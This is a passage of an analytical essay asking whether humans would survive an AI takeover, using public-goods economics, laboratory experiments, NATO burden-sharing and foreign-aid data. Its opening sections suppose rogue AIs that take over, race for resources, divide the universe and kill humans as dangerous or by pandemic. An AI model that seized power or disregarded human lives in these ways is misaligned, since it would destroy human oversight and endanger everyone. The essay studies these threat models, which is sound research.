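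*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. People did not extend property rights to dodos, or even consistently to people from other cultures. An interview with Assadi in episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, discusses one such case, the British settlers in Tasmania, who had a system of property among themselves but still took the Tasmanians' land.

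Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might recognise only one another's rights. This is a strong objection to relying on AIs to respect human property, but a weaker one to relying on a smaller AI, which could still own the place where humans live. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the law protects pets because people care about pets. A neighbour who dislikes a dog usually leaves it alone because it belongs to someone. Humans might be safe in the same limited way, for as long as their owner kept its property and still wanted them.

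Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could survive by trading with a powerful AI. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight needed to keep it alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

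### When no affordable price exists

The smaller AI's offer works only if the dominant AI loses little by waiting. The losses in the first two rows below come from Greenblatt's estimates, and the other figures are invented. Each loss is a share of all long-run resources, and the smaller AI is willing to give up a billionth of those resources.

| The dominant AI | Lowest price it would accept | Does the smaller AI pay? |
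|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent and would keep humans as uploads | A trillionth | Yes, easily |
| Is indifferent and would keep humans physically alive | Up to a billionth | Yes, but perhaps only just |
| Would give up a millionth to have humans dead | A millionth | No |
| Would lose a tenth of its final holdings by waiting | A tenth | No |

If the dominant AI wants humans dead as an end in itself, then to save them the smaller AI has to offer it something it wants more. In the third row, that takes everything the smaller AI owns. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely but possible. Humans are prominent in AI training, so an AI might acquire strange preferences about them, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably care about something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

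A dominant AI might also want humans dead because it considers them dangerous. Soares argues that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone is easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without adding much to the resources needed to keep that person alive. If so, the danger from humans would give a secure AI little extra reason to kill them, but it could matter much more during the takeover, when the AI might not yet have the guards.

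The last row of the table describes an industrial race. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster hardly affects how much all the AIs can obtain together, but it can greatly increase one AI's share. An AI that waits alone might therefore lose a tenth from a delay that would lose the AIs only a billionth if they waited together. That tenth is 100,000 times as much as the smaller AI owns.

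Greenblatt also says a small motivation might fail to keep humans alive if AIs are racing and can't coordinate, provided that doing so would take a substantial fraction of each AI's resources. If the racing AIs all agreed to pause for the same month, none would fall behind, and keeping humans alive would again take only about a billionth of their resources. But an AI that refused would gain on the others. Greenblatt notes that if even some AIs want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

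A large lead over other AIs can therefore both help and endanger humans. An AI with no serious rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month, so it would need little in exchange for sparing humans. But it can also seize a smaller AI's resources more easily. Humans have the best prospects under an indifferent AI that is too far ahead to be in a race but not strong enough to take other AIs' resources without risk. No one has estimated how wide that range is.

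Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, smaller AIs may have nothing secure to offer, and the dominant AI's motives matter most. If Christiano's concern about conflict is more accurate, even a dominant AI that cares about humans may decide it can't slow down for them.

### Whether more AIs would help

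Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that creating a thousand different AIs in the hope that one cares about humans won't help if they all want slightly different strange things. Even if one caring AI with a millionth of all resources could be enough, at least some of the AIs must want flourishing people to exist, and must keep wanting this when they have far more options than they do now.

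The disagreement is partly about one probability. Suppose each AI independently has a chance q of caring in the right way. The chance that at least one of N AIs does is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With a thousand AIs, this is about 63 percent if q is one in a thousand, but only one in a million if q is one in a billion. Assuming that the AIs are independent is also generous, because companies train them by similar methods on similar data. If one AI fails to care about humans, the others probably fail for the same reason. Greenblatt's 85 percent is a judgement about how AIs in general will turn out, so having more AIs would not bring it much closer to certainty.

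Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is that one would benefit from killing a large part of humanity, perhaps with a pandemic. Failed attempts to seize power could also kill many people. A caring AI that had compensated the dominant AI for its patience would still have to compensate or restrain every other AI capable of such an attack.

Cooperation among AIs would not be enough by itself to protect humans either. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples. At least one party to the negotiations must want humans to live, and must own something the others can't simply take.

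## Laboratory experiments with people of unequal stakes and wealth

Economists have often put groups of people in the position the AIs would be in, though with only a few dollars at stake. In a public goods experiment, each member of a small group receives some tokens, such as 20, and privately chooses how many to keep and how many to put in a shared account. In a common version with three players, a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a token in the shared account is worth 0.5 to each player, whoever put it there. Contributing a token therefore loses the giver 0.5 but raises the group's total by 0.5. Players who want only to earn money will give nothing, though they would all earn more if everyone gave everything. After each round the players learn what the others gave, and the experimenter pays them in cash at the end. People usually give a good deal at first and little by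 the end of ten or so rounds.

### A member who gains by paying alone

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, ran the first experiment to compare Olson's privileged groups with ordinary ones. They put 81 people in Amsterdam into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In the ordinary groups, every contributed token paid 0.5 to each member. In the privileged groups, one randomly chosen member got 1.5 from each token, and so made a net gain of 0.5 on each token they contributed, while the other two still lost 0.5 on each of theirs. All members had the same 20 tokens per round, so the experiment tests whether a group relies on the member with the largest stake, not on the richest.

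Nobody could punish anyone else in the version below. The predictions assume that players want only money.

| | Predicted tokens per round | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|
| High-stake member of a privileged group | 20 | 17.0 |
| Each other member of a privileged group | 0 | 4.5 |
| Each member of an ordinary group | 0 | 4.2 |
| Total in a privileged group | 20 | 26.0 |
| Total in an ordinary group | 0 | 12.6 |

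The low-stake members gave almost the same amount whether or not their group included someone with a strong reason to contribute, so the high-stake member's giving had little effect on theirs. The game is a poor test of crowding out, though, because each additional token in the account is worth the same however many are already there.

Giving fell over time in both kinds of group. By the last round, the ordinary groups gave almost nothing, while the privileged groups gave 20.4 tokens on average, about what the high-stake member would give alone. How much a group gave by then depended almost entirely on whether it had a high-stake member. This is the best laboratory support for the claim about the most powerful AI, provided that "most powerful" means having the most at stake.

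The high-stake members also held back about 3 of their 20 tokens, although they lost money on every token they kept, which Olson's theory doesn't predict. They gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, and Reuben and Riedl interpret this as punishment. They stopped holding back in the last round, when there was no later behaviour to influence. These members gave less without any means of making a binding threat, although Olson doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to give less.

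A generous example may work better if the giver loses by it. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues compared two kinds of team in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice* (2009), each with one member who had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. The others were more inclined to cooperate when the strong member lost by giving than when giving was in that member's own interest. In a privileged group the strong member gains by giving, so the others have little reason to feel they owe anything in return. An AI that used its resources to keep humans alive because it wanted them to live might also find it hard to inspire others to contribute.

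When stakes are unequal, one person's sacrifice may do little to persuade others to give. Yu and Kocher (2020) studied groups of four in which two members got a higher return from the public good, but all four still lost money by giving. One member, the leader, gave first as an example to the others. Having a leader made only a small difference to contributions. Leaders who volunteered set better examples than those the experimenters appointed, especially if the volunteers were low-return members, but their followers also took more advantage of them.

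### What punishment changes

In the other half of Reuben and Riedl's experiment, players saw what everyone had given and could then pay one token to deduct three from another member. Contributions rose from 12.6 to 47.2 tokens out of a possible 60 in ordinary groups, but only from 26.0 to 37.1 in privileged groups. With just six groups of each kind, the final difference is not statistically significant, but the privileged groups clearly no longer gave more than the ordinary ones.

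Reuben and Riedl trace the weak effect to both sides. High-stake members did punish free riders, but the size of their fines depended little on how much the target had given. After a fine, low-stake members who had given nothing raised their contributions only about half as much as free riders in ordinary groups did. Early in the game, low-stake members also seem to have fined the high-stake member simply for having the advantage. This is probably because the two sides disagreed about what was fair. Equal contributions look fair to the high-stake member, who gains from every token contributed, but they leave the low-stake members further behind.

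Punishment also raised the high-stake members' earnings from 42.0 to 52.4 tokens per round and lowered the others' earnings from 28.5 to 24.2. Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small occurred only when members could not punish each other.

These results count against the view that how much a group provides depends only on how much its largest member cares. Once players could fine each other, three people with modest stakes provided at least as much as a group that included someone who would have paid for the good alone. A set of AIs that each cared moderately about humans might do the same if they could penalise each other at little loss to themselves. But purely self-interested players wouldn't pay to punish anyone, so the outcome in ordinary groups depended on people's willingness to spend their own money on fines.

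### Whether the rich pay

Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996), in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, tested the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model by varying income inequality within groups. The model predicts that a group will contribute more to the public good as its members' incomes become more unequal, and the groups' total contributions fitted this prediction. But members with low incomes gave more than predicted, and members with high incomes gave less.

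The model got the division of the burden wrong, but its two errors roughly cancelled out, so it got the total right. Someone who looked only at how much a group provided would have thought the rich contributed a larger share than they did.

One possible explanation is that people compare the share of income they give with the share that others give. Chan, Godby and colleagues model this in *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods*, where people feel distress if their share is above or below the average. Poorer people then have a reason to give even if richer people have already provided plenty, and richer people have a reason not to give too much more than the rest.

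A norm of equal shares changes the outcome much less when one party owns nearly everything. Among the earlier four AIs with 900, 50, 30 and 20 units, the dominant one provides all 9 units. If each AI instead gave 0.9 percent of its resources, the total would still be 9 units, and the dominant AI would contribute 8.1 of them. The smaller AIs would no longer free ride, but they would contribute too little to replace the dominant one.

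Buckley and Croson (2006) also found that poorer people gave more than theory suggests, this time in a game where each contributed token was worth the same however much others gave. Models of altruism and of dislike for inequality generally predict that people with less will give fewer tokens or a smaller share of what they have. Instead, the poorer players gave about as many tokens as the richer ones, and so a larger share.

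The largest recent study, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026), found a slightly different result. It recruited nearly 1,700 students in Beijing for 16 versions of the game. In most versions, two players received a total of 48 tokens per round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12, and played for about 20 rounds. When endowments were unequal, the richer player usually gave more tokens than the poorer one but a smaller share of their endowment. Together with the earlier results, this makes it fairly safe to say that poorer people carry more of the burden than a model of self-interested giving implies. It is less clear whether inequality raises or lowers total giving. Reuben and Riedl list experiments in which unequal endowments reduced contributions, increased them or made no difference.

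Wang and colleagues' study also helps explain when a poor player can influence a rich one. In half of the versions, the experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by a number that measured how productive it was, and the two players split the result equally. Suppose the rich player has 36 tokens and a multiplier of 1.9, while the poor player has 12 tokens and a multiplier of 1.3. If both give everything, the account holds

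36 × 1.9 + 12 × 1.3 = 84,

and each gets 42. The rich player can do no better than 36 if cooperation breaks down completely, so the poor player has a useful threat. If the multipliers are the other way round, the account holds only 69.6 and each gets 34.8. The rich player would rather keep the 36 tokens, so no threat to stop giving can make full cooperation worthwhile.

Both players gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds when the richer player was also the more productive one, but in only 18.3 percent when the richer player was less productive. *Social dilemmas among unequals*, an earlier study of endowments and productivity, had found that cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was less productive. In Beijing, cooperation under that condition was weaker than in any other version but remained fairly stable, with pairs giving about 55 percent of their tokens.

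*Social dilemmas among unequals* explains that reciprocity requires members to have enough leverage over each other. A dominant AI that owned 90 percent of all resources would have little to lose if small AIs stopped contributing. People give more than theory predicts partly because they expect something back, but the small AIs could offer the dominant one very little.

### Crowding out

In the 1993 paper that gave the example of a dollar moved between two pockets, Andreoni also tested whether contributors cut their gifts by the full amount of a tax, as the neutrality result implies. Some groups played without a tax, while in others the experimenter first moved some of each player's tokens into the public good. Taxed players cut their gifts by only about 71 percent of the tax, so the total contribution rose. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving.

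In such a game, players may also give in order to influence one another, or because they misjudge what the others will do. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Bolton and Katok removed these complications by letting one person divide money with another who had no say. In one version, the giver began with $18 and the recipient with $2. In the second, they began with $15 and $5, as if a government had already transferred $3 from the giver to the recipient. A giver who cares only about how much each person ends up with should give exactly $3 less in the second version. Gifts fell by less than that, which again points to a warm glow.

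Even if AIs cut their gifts only as much as these people did when others gave, the dominant AI might still be the only one to give. In the earlier example, the AI with 50 units would give 0.5 alone. If it cut that gift by 0.7 for each unit that others gave, instead of 0.99, it would still stop giving once they gave about 0.71, and the dominant AI gives 9. To keep contributing, the smaller AI would need a reason to give that did not fade as others gave more, such as a strong warm glow.

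### Giving in turn

James Andreoni, Paul Brown and Lise Vesterlund tested Varian's prediction about first movers in 2002 with pairs who had almost equal stakes. Early movers tried to exploit their position at first, but the players ended up giving nearly equal amounts, and by the end it made little difference whether they moved in turn or at the same time. In another game in the same study, only the larger of the two gifts counted, so there was no point in sharing the cost, and people behaved much as the theory predicted.

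With such similar stakes, theory predicted a difference of only one token between the totals in the two main games. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment with more unequal stakes, in which 192 people in Nottingham played 15 rounds in pairs, with a new random partner and 17 tokens each round. If the other player gave nothing, one player in each pair (the high player) would do best to give 15 tokens, while the other (the low player) would do best to give 6 in one version of the game and 2 in the other.

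| Low player's best gift alone | Order | Predicted total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both at once | 15 | 14.3 |
| 6 | Low player first | 15 | 13.3 |
| 6 | High player first | 6 | 10.2 |
| 2 | Average of all three orders | 15 | 14.3 |

The total gifts again fit the theory better than the way the players split them. In the first version, when both players chose at once, the theory predicted that the high player would give all 15 tokens, but on average that player gave 10.5 and the other gave 3.8. Letting the high player go first reduced provision, as Varian predicted, but only by about half the predicted amount.

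Moving first to free ride also didn't benefit the first mover. The high player earned an average of 1,203 points when moving first, which was below the predicted 1,340 and less than they would have earned by choosing at the same time as the other player. When the low player moved first and would have given 6 if alone, the second mover punished the first in nearly half of the games, mostly after very small gifts. This punishment became more common as people gained experience, while rewards for generous first movers became rarer.

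In the second version, behaviour matched the prediction almost exactly when the low player would have given only 2 alone and the high player moved first. The high player usually contributed nearly everything and the low player free rode. A fairer outcome would have required the low player to reward the high player for contributing, and few did. The high player couldn't punish free riding, having already moved. Of these experiments, this case is the closest to a dominant AI with much more at stake than the rest, and fairness made the least difference in it.

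In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would move first. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, let two donors with unequal incomes, whose preferences were like those in the logarithmic example, choose whether to lead or follow. In theory, when the income gap is small, each donor should want to lead to leave more of the cost to the other. The amounts people gave were consistent with the theory, but the timing wasn't, because poorer players tended to lead and richer ones to follow. If AIs with similar levels of concern did the same, humans would avoid the harmful case in which the largest AI commits to giving nothing before the others act.

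Itaya and colleagues also describe an experiment by Daniele Nosenzo and Martin Sefton, who predicted that players who dislike inequality might both wait instead of committing first. Their laboratory results supported this prediction.

### Goods that need a minimum contribution

All these goods could vary in quantity, but human survival may be all or nothing. Diekmann's two-player experiments suggested that when one contribution is enough, the player with more at stake tends to make it. Bolle and Spiller studied a wider class of games in which each player either contributes or doesn't, and the group gets the good if enough players contribute. Players with the same ratio of cost to benefit contributed equally often. The results moderately supported Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria, but not the idea that players simply settle on the least risky equilibrium.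 This weakens one reason to expect the AI with more at stake to contribute, because the earlier two-AI example based that prediction on a comparison of risks.

Wang and colleagues provide a more detailed test. In the other half of their experiment, each player received a reward of 20 tokens if the pair's contributions reached a threshold, and no reward otherwise. Contributions above the threshold were wasted. Some players were three times as productive as their partners. The costs below follow from the rules of the game.

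| Version | Rich or more productive player's cost of paying alone | Other player's cost of paying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24 | 24 |
| One player richer | 24 | Cannot afford it |
| One player more productive | 16 | Cannot afford it |
| Richer player more productive | 20 | Cannot afford it |
| Poorer player more productive | 36 (the rich player) | 12 (the poor player) |

A player gains by paying alone if doing so costs less than 20 tokens. Two versions of the experiment therefore create a privileged group in Olson's sense. In one, the players have equal endowments. In the other, the poorer player is more productive and is the one who would pay alone.

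In every version, the most common outcome was for each player to give half their tokens, just enough to reach the threshold. When one player would gain by paying alone, the other usually still gave something. It was fairly common for one player to pay alone only when the richer player was also more productive, although paying alone then cost exactly as much as the reward.

Pairs reached the threshold less often in all three versions with unequal endowments, including the one in which the poorer player would have gained by paying alone. That player would have had to give up all 12 tokens and would have ended the round with 20, while the rich player ended with 56. Many people might reject that split even though it would leave them 8 tokens better off. Being a privileged group therefore did not guarantee the good when the member who would gain by paying alone was poor.

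Many of these pairs failed in the first few rounds because they gave too much or too little while learning what to expect from each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that some players thought both should give the same number of tokens, while others thought both should give the same share. Pairs improved with practice, but unequal groups of four did worse than equal groups throughout the game. If AIs get only one chance to keep humans alive, the early rounds are more relevant, and inequality hurt pairs most in those rounds.

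### How far people resemble AIs

People seem to depart from the predictions mainly because of fairness norms, reciprocity and the warm glow of giving. An AI that wanted humans to live but had none of these motives would probably behave more as the theory predicts. Small AIs would then free ride more completely than poor people do, and the dominant AI's concern would matter more. The dominant AI would also have no urge to hold back resources from humans because another AI hadn't contributed its share. But AIs without these motives would be unwilling to punish free riders if doing so used up their own resources, and they might have no shared idea of a fair split to help them reach a threshold.

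The stakes were also tiny. Reuben and Riedl paid people an average of about $17.50, and Wang and colleagues paid about 9 euros for the two-player games. A person may give up a few dollars to avoid feeling unfair, but an AI might not give up a galaxy for the same reason. On the other hand, if saving humans took only a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI would give up a smaller share of what it has than a student who gives away half of 24 tokens.

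Inequality in the laboratory was also mild. The high-stake members of Reuben and Riedl's privileged groups got three times as much from each token as the others, and Wang and colleagues' rich players had three times as many tokens as the poor. One AI might own thousands of times as much as another, and nobody has tested gaps that large. The Nottingham results suggest that very unequal stakes can make people behave more as the theory predicts, but this happened fully in only one of the three orders of play.

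In the group experiments, contributors also benefited from the public good, so a high-stake player who gave less to punish free riders lost money along with them. A dominant AI that withheld resources from humans to punish free-riding AIs would lose only something it cared about slightly, but the humans could die because of a dispute between AIs over who should provide for them.

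## Evidence from states and donors that dominate a public good

Governments face the same problem as the students in these experiments, with far more at stake. In 2025 the members of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, spent about $1.4 trillion on defence, and the United States paid 59 percent of it. Like the AIs, these states have no higher authority that can tax them into contributing. But nobody controls the conditions as an experimenter would, and when a large contributor changes its mind, other things usually change too.

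### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the idea to countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, a year after *The Logic of Collective Action*. Forces that deter an attack on one ally usually deter attacks on the others, so defence is a public good within an alliance. Without income effects, their imaginary country Big Atlantis pays for all the defence and its ally Little Atlantis pays nothing, as in Olson's simple case.

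Income effects weaken this result but don't remove it. Suppose the two countries have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice as many people and spends twice as much on defence. Each citizen then gives up the same amount and places the same value on a little more defence. The extra defence is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it has twice as many citizens, but it costs both countries the same. They can't both be satisfied with their current spending, so Big Atlantis spends more or Little Atlantis spends less, and Big Atlantis bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

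Larger allies should therefore spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income and by that percentage in 1964. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its income and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 percent, but it was using its forces against an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that such national aims make allies spend more than the theory implies.

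Their most persuasive evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, for which the allies had negotiated what percentage of any spending each would pay. An ally that wanted more of these facilities therefore paid only part of the extra cost. The correlation between income and the percentage of income spent on them was −0.54, so smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income. These allies also had private reasons to pay, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

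The United States pays about 14.9 percent of NATO's common funds, under a formula based on national income, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). If AIs agreed to split all spending on humans this way, the dominant one might spend much less than it would alone, even if it cared just as much.

Olson had already doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to give less. The 1966 paper adds that carrying out such a threat might do irreversible damage. If the United States had cut its defence spending to nothing and the Soviet Union had then conquered it, any later savings would have been useless. A dominant AI that wanted humans to live would have similar trouble convincing others that it would let humans die.

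They allow one exception to disproportionate sharing. In all-out war, a country may spend everything that an ally's help saves it on more defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American strength grew. An AI with only slight concern for humans is very far from this case.

### What later tests found

Todd Sandler and John Forbes calculated in 1980 that the correlation had fallen from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975, and attributed the decline to changes in NATO's strategy. Repeating the ranking with the figures in NATO's annual report for 2025 gives about 0.29 for 2014 and very close to zero for 2025.

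| Year | US share of members' combined income | US share of their defence spending | Correlation between size and percentage spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60% | 71% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 50% | 73% | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 52% | 59% | About 0 |

The correlation between economic size and defense burden counts the United States as one country among many, so it can be zero even while the United States pays more than its share. Among the other allies, size no longer predicts the percentage of income spent on defense. Poland and the Baltic states spend a much larger percentage than Italy or Canada.

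It's also unclear how much of the American share pays for the common defence. Neumayer and Plumper (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, point out that larger countries have wider military interests, so they might spend more even without allies to protect. To reduce this problem, they studied the growth of military spending from 1956 to 1988 instead of its level. They estimated how strongly each smaller ally responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending whenever it was faster than American growth. They counted an ally as a free rider if its two responses added up to less than full matching.

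Nearly all the smaller allies free rode by this measure, but the smallest did so no more than the middle-sized ones. That contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction about size, though not the broader idea that the others rely on the largest member.

*Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, rather than NATO alone, and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's income free ride. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* calls the evidence "mixed at best". So the prediction that small allies leave defence to the dominant one is much less secure than the 1966 result suggests.

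### Less American commitment or more Russian threat

In recent years, the United States' NATO allies appear to have filled a gap in defence spending. Between 2014 and 2025, NATO's European members and Canada roughly doubled their spending, from $279 billion to $574 billion in 2021 prices. American spending rose only from $747 billion to $838 billion, and fell from 3.7 to 3.2 percent of national income. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports NATO estimates for 2026 of $634 billion for the allies and $850 billion for the United States.

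But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which gave the allies a reason to spend more even if American commitment had stayed the same. The timing suggests the invasion mattered a great deal.

| Year | Real change in US spending | Real change in allies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −5.4% | +3.7% |
| 2023 | +1.1% | +8.2% |
| 2024 | +7.8% | +19.4% |
| 2025 | −1.4% | +19.6% |

The allies' spending grew equally fast in 2024, when the United States spent more, and in 2025, when it spent slightly less. CSIS calculates that from 2022 to 2025 the allies increased their spending by 54 percent in real terms, while the United States added nearly $59 billion. If the allies had simply been replacing American money, an American increase should have slowed the growth in their own spending.

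Geography also suggests that the threat from Russia raised spending. Lithuania's defence spending rose from 0.9 percent of national income in 2014 to 4 percent in 2025, and Latvia's from 1 to 3.7 percent. ICDS estimates Lithuania's 2026 figure at 5.33 percent. In the model's terms, Russia made several members care more about the public good at once, so provision can rise even if the dominant member's concern doesn't change.

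Fear of Russia explains some of the other increases less well. Canada, Spain, Belgium, Portugal and Albania all reported spending exactly 2.00 percent in 2025, after increases of 32 to 58 percent in a single year. Five countries at such different distances from Russia are unlikely to have chosen the same figure independently. They were aiming at a target NATO set in 2014, which the American government was pressing them to meet. Some of the reported figures were also too high. ICDS says later figures put Albania at only 1.48 percent.

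American pressure went beyond targets. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants Europeans to take over the main responsibility for their continent's conventional defense. In June 2026, according to CSIS, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that American "dues" to NATO would depend on whether others met their targets. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* argues that such pressure works when allies believe they could be abandoned and badly need protection. A new outside threat therefore makes American pressure more effective, which is one reason it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

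None of this shows what the allies would do if the United States stopped paying. Its spending has stayed near $850 billion since 2024. The allies increased theirs by about $94 billion in 2025, which was large by their own standards but only a ninth of the American budget. They wouldn't need to replace all of that budget, since much of it serves American aims elsewhere, but they have not yet replaced even the part that protects Europe.

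The allies, including Lithuania, also fear for their own safety. An AI that slightly prefers humans to live loses little if they die, so it has a much weaker reason than Lithuania to act when the largest contributor hesitates.

### Whether a few middling powers can replace a dominant one

Scholars of international relations have debated a similar question about the world economy. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a country able and willing to stabilise the system. Britain had become too weak, and the United States was not yet willing. Others developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open trade and international order depend on one dominant state. This resembles the claim that humans depend on the dominant AI.

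Duncan Snidal replied in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that the theory assumes, without good reason, that states can't act together. He used Thomas Schelling's idea of the smallest group whose members would gain by cooperating even if everyone else free rode. If that group is small, a few middling powers may be able to provide the good.

The all-or-nothing example shows how this could work for AIs. Suppose keeping humans alive takes resources worth C, and three AIs each value human survival at 0.6C. None would provide all of C alone. But two of them could provide 0.5C each and come out 0.1C ahead, even if the third gave nothing. Neither would want to withdraw, because humans would then die. Schelling's number is two here. In the earlier example of a hundred AIs that each valued human survival at 0.05C, it is 21, and a group of that size is harder to form.

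Snidal concluded that the decline of a dominant state might even encourage cooperation. While that state pays for everything, the middling powers have no reason to organise. Once it stops paying, each may have a large enough stake to make joint action worthwhile. As with Sally and the street lamp, their earlier inaction is weak evidence about what they would do without the dominant state.

He also questioned whether dominance always benefits the weak. A dominant state might force others to pay for an order that mainly serves itself, and countries can exclude each other from some supposed public goods, such as open trade. For AIs, the weak point in his argument is that each of the three would prefer to be the one left out of the coalition. States can spend years negotiating over this, but humans might not survive if AIs took that long.

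### When the largest health donor withdrew

Governments that pay for HIV drugs or malaria nets abroad resemble a caring AI more than allies do, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Olson and Zeckhauser treated foreign aid as a public good among donors, to the extent that they all want poor countries to develop. In 1960, donors with larger national incomes tended to give a larger percentage of that income, with a correlation of 0.77. In a different dataset for 1962, the correlation was 0.44, just short of statistical significance with only 12 countries. Olson and Zeckhauser suspected that donors' private interests in particular countries, such as former colonies, also affected how much they gave.

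The United States, the largest donor of health aid, abruptly cut its support in 2025. In July, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that American health aid would fall by 67 percent from its 2024 level, or more than $9 billion. It expected health aid from all donors to fall by 21 percent, to about $39 billion.

The Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model predicts that donors who are already giving will replace most of the loss from such a withdrawal. In the earlier example of two AIs with 450 units each, provision falls only from 4.52 to 4.5 if one becomes indifferent. Britain, France and Germany were all giving to health before the American cuts, so the model implies that they would have given more in response.

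The institute expected all three to give less, estimating cuts of 39 percent for Britain, 33 percent for France and 12 percent for Germany, together about $1.7 billion. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the main statistics on aid, projected that total official aid, for health and everything else, would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year. It noted that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had all already reduced their aid in 2024.

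This test is imperfect because the other donors may have become less willing to give for their own reasons. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would lower aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence. In Britain, at least, greater concern about defence reduced spending on another public good.

The British figures also suggest that governments don't choose aid budgets as the model assumes. A government that aims to give a fixed percentage of national income resembles Forethought's actor that sets aside a fixed share of its resources, so it doesn't give more when a large donor leaves. If AIs budgeted like this, a smaller AI that cared about humanity would still provide some help, but if the dominant AI withdrew, total help would fall by about as much as it had contributed.

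Most health aid survived the American withdrawal, but losing even part of it can cause deaths. A study in *The Lancet* (Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cuts to the American aid agency USAID could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million), including more than 4 million among children under five. The model assumes the cuts continue, so new money from elsewhere could reduce the number of deaths.

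### One country's search for asteroids

The search for asteroids that could hit Earth comes closer to having a single payer. One good survey can warn every country. NASA, the American space agency, said in 2013 that observatories it funded had found about 98 percent of the known near-Earth objects. Its inspector general reported the next year that the agency's annual budget for this work had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million.

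That is a tiny sum for the United States, and its own interest in not being hit is probably enough to justify spending it. If so, the world is a privileged group for this good by Olson's definition, and other countries have had little reason to run large surveys of their own. If an AI could keep humans alive with a similarly tiny share of its resources, it might do so without waiting for others.

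The case also shows how a sole payer can provide too little. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By then, astronomers had found fewer than half. The United States had a reason to weigh the cost against the danger to Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people an impact could threaten.

The United States has also never stopped paying, so we can't tell from its record who would replace it. Other countries can contribute; for example, the European Space Agency launched the Hera spacecraft in 2024 to examine an asteroid that NASA had deliberately struck two years earlier. But an agency that can add to another's project may not be willing to take over all of it.

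### Why so many people give to charity

Charity is the hardest case for the theory that only the largest contributor matters. The large-group theorem implies that only the very richest should give. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) quotes the evidence Andreoni cited against this in 1988. More than 85 percent of American households gave to charity. In 1971 average gifts ranged from $70 in the poorest quarter of households to $350 in the richest, so poorer people made real contributions. Each extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents, rather than nearly a dollar.

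Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, found even less crowding out. They followed private donations and American government funding to 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. The donors were unlikely to use the organisations' services, so any fall in giving when others gave more would suggest that they cared about the total given. Ribar and Wilhelm controlled for lasting differences between organisations, changes of leadership and changes in need, and found that gifts fell little if at all when the government gave more or when similar organisations had more to spend.

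Laboratory experiments had found much stronger crowding out, and so had studies of the 1930s, when private welfare contributions in the United States declined as public relief grew. Ribar and Wilhelm think both results could be right, because the number of donors matters. They consider donors who care about the total provided but also get a warm glow from giving.

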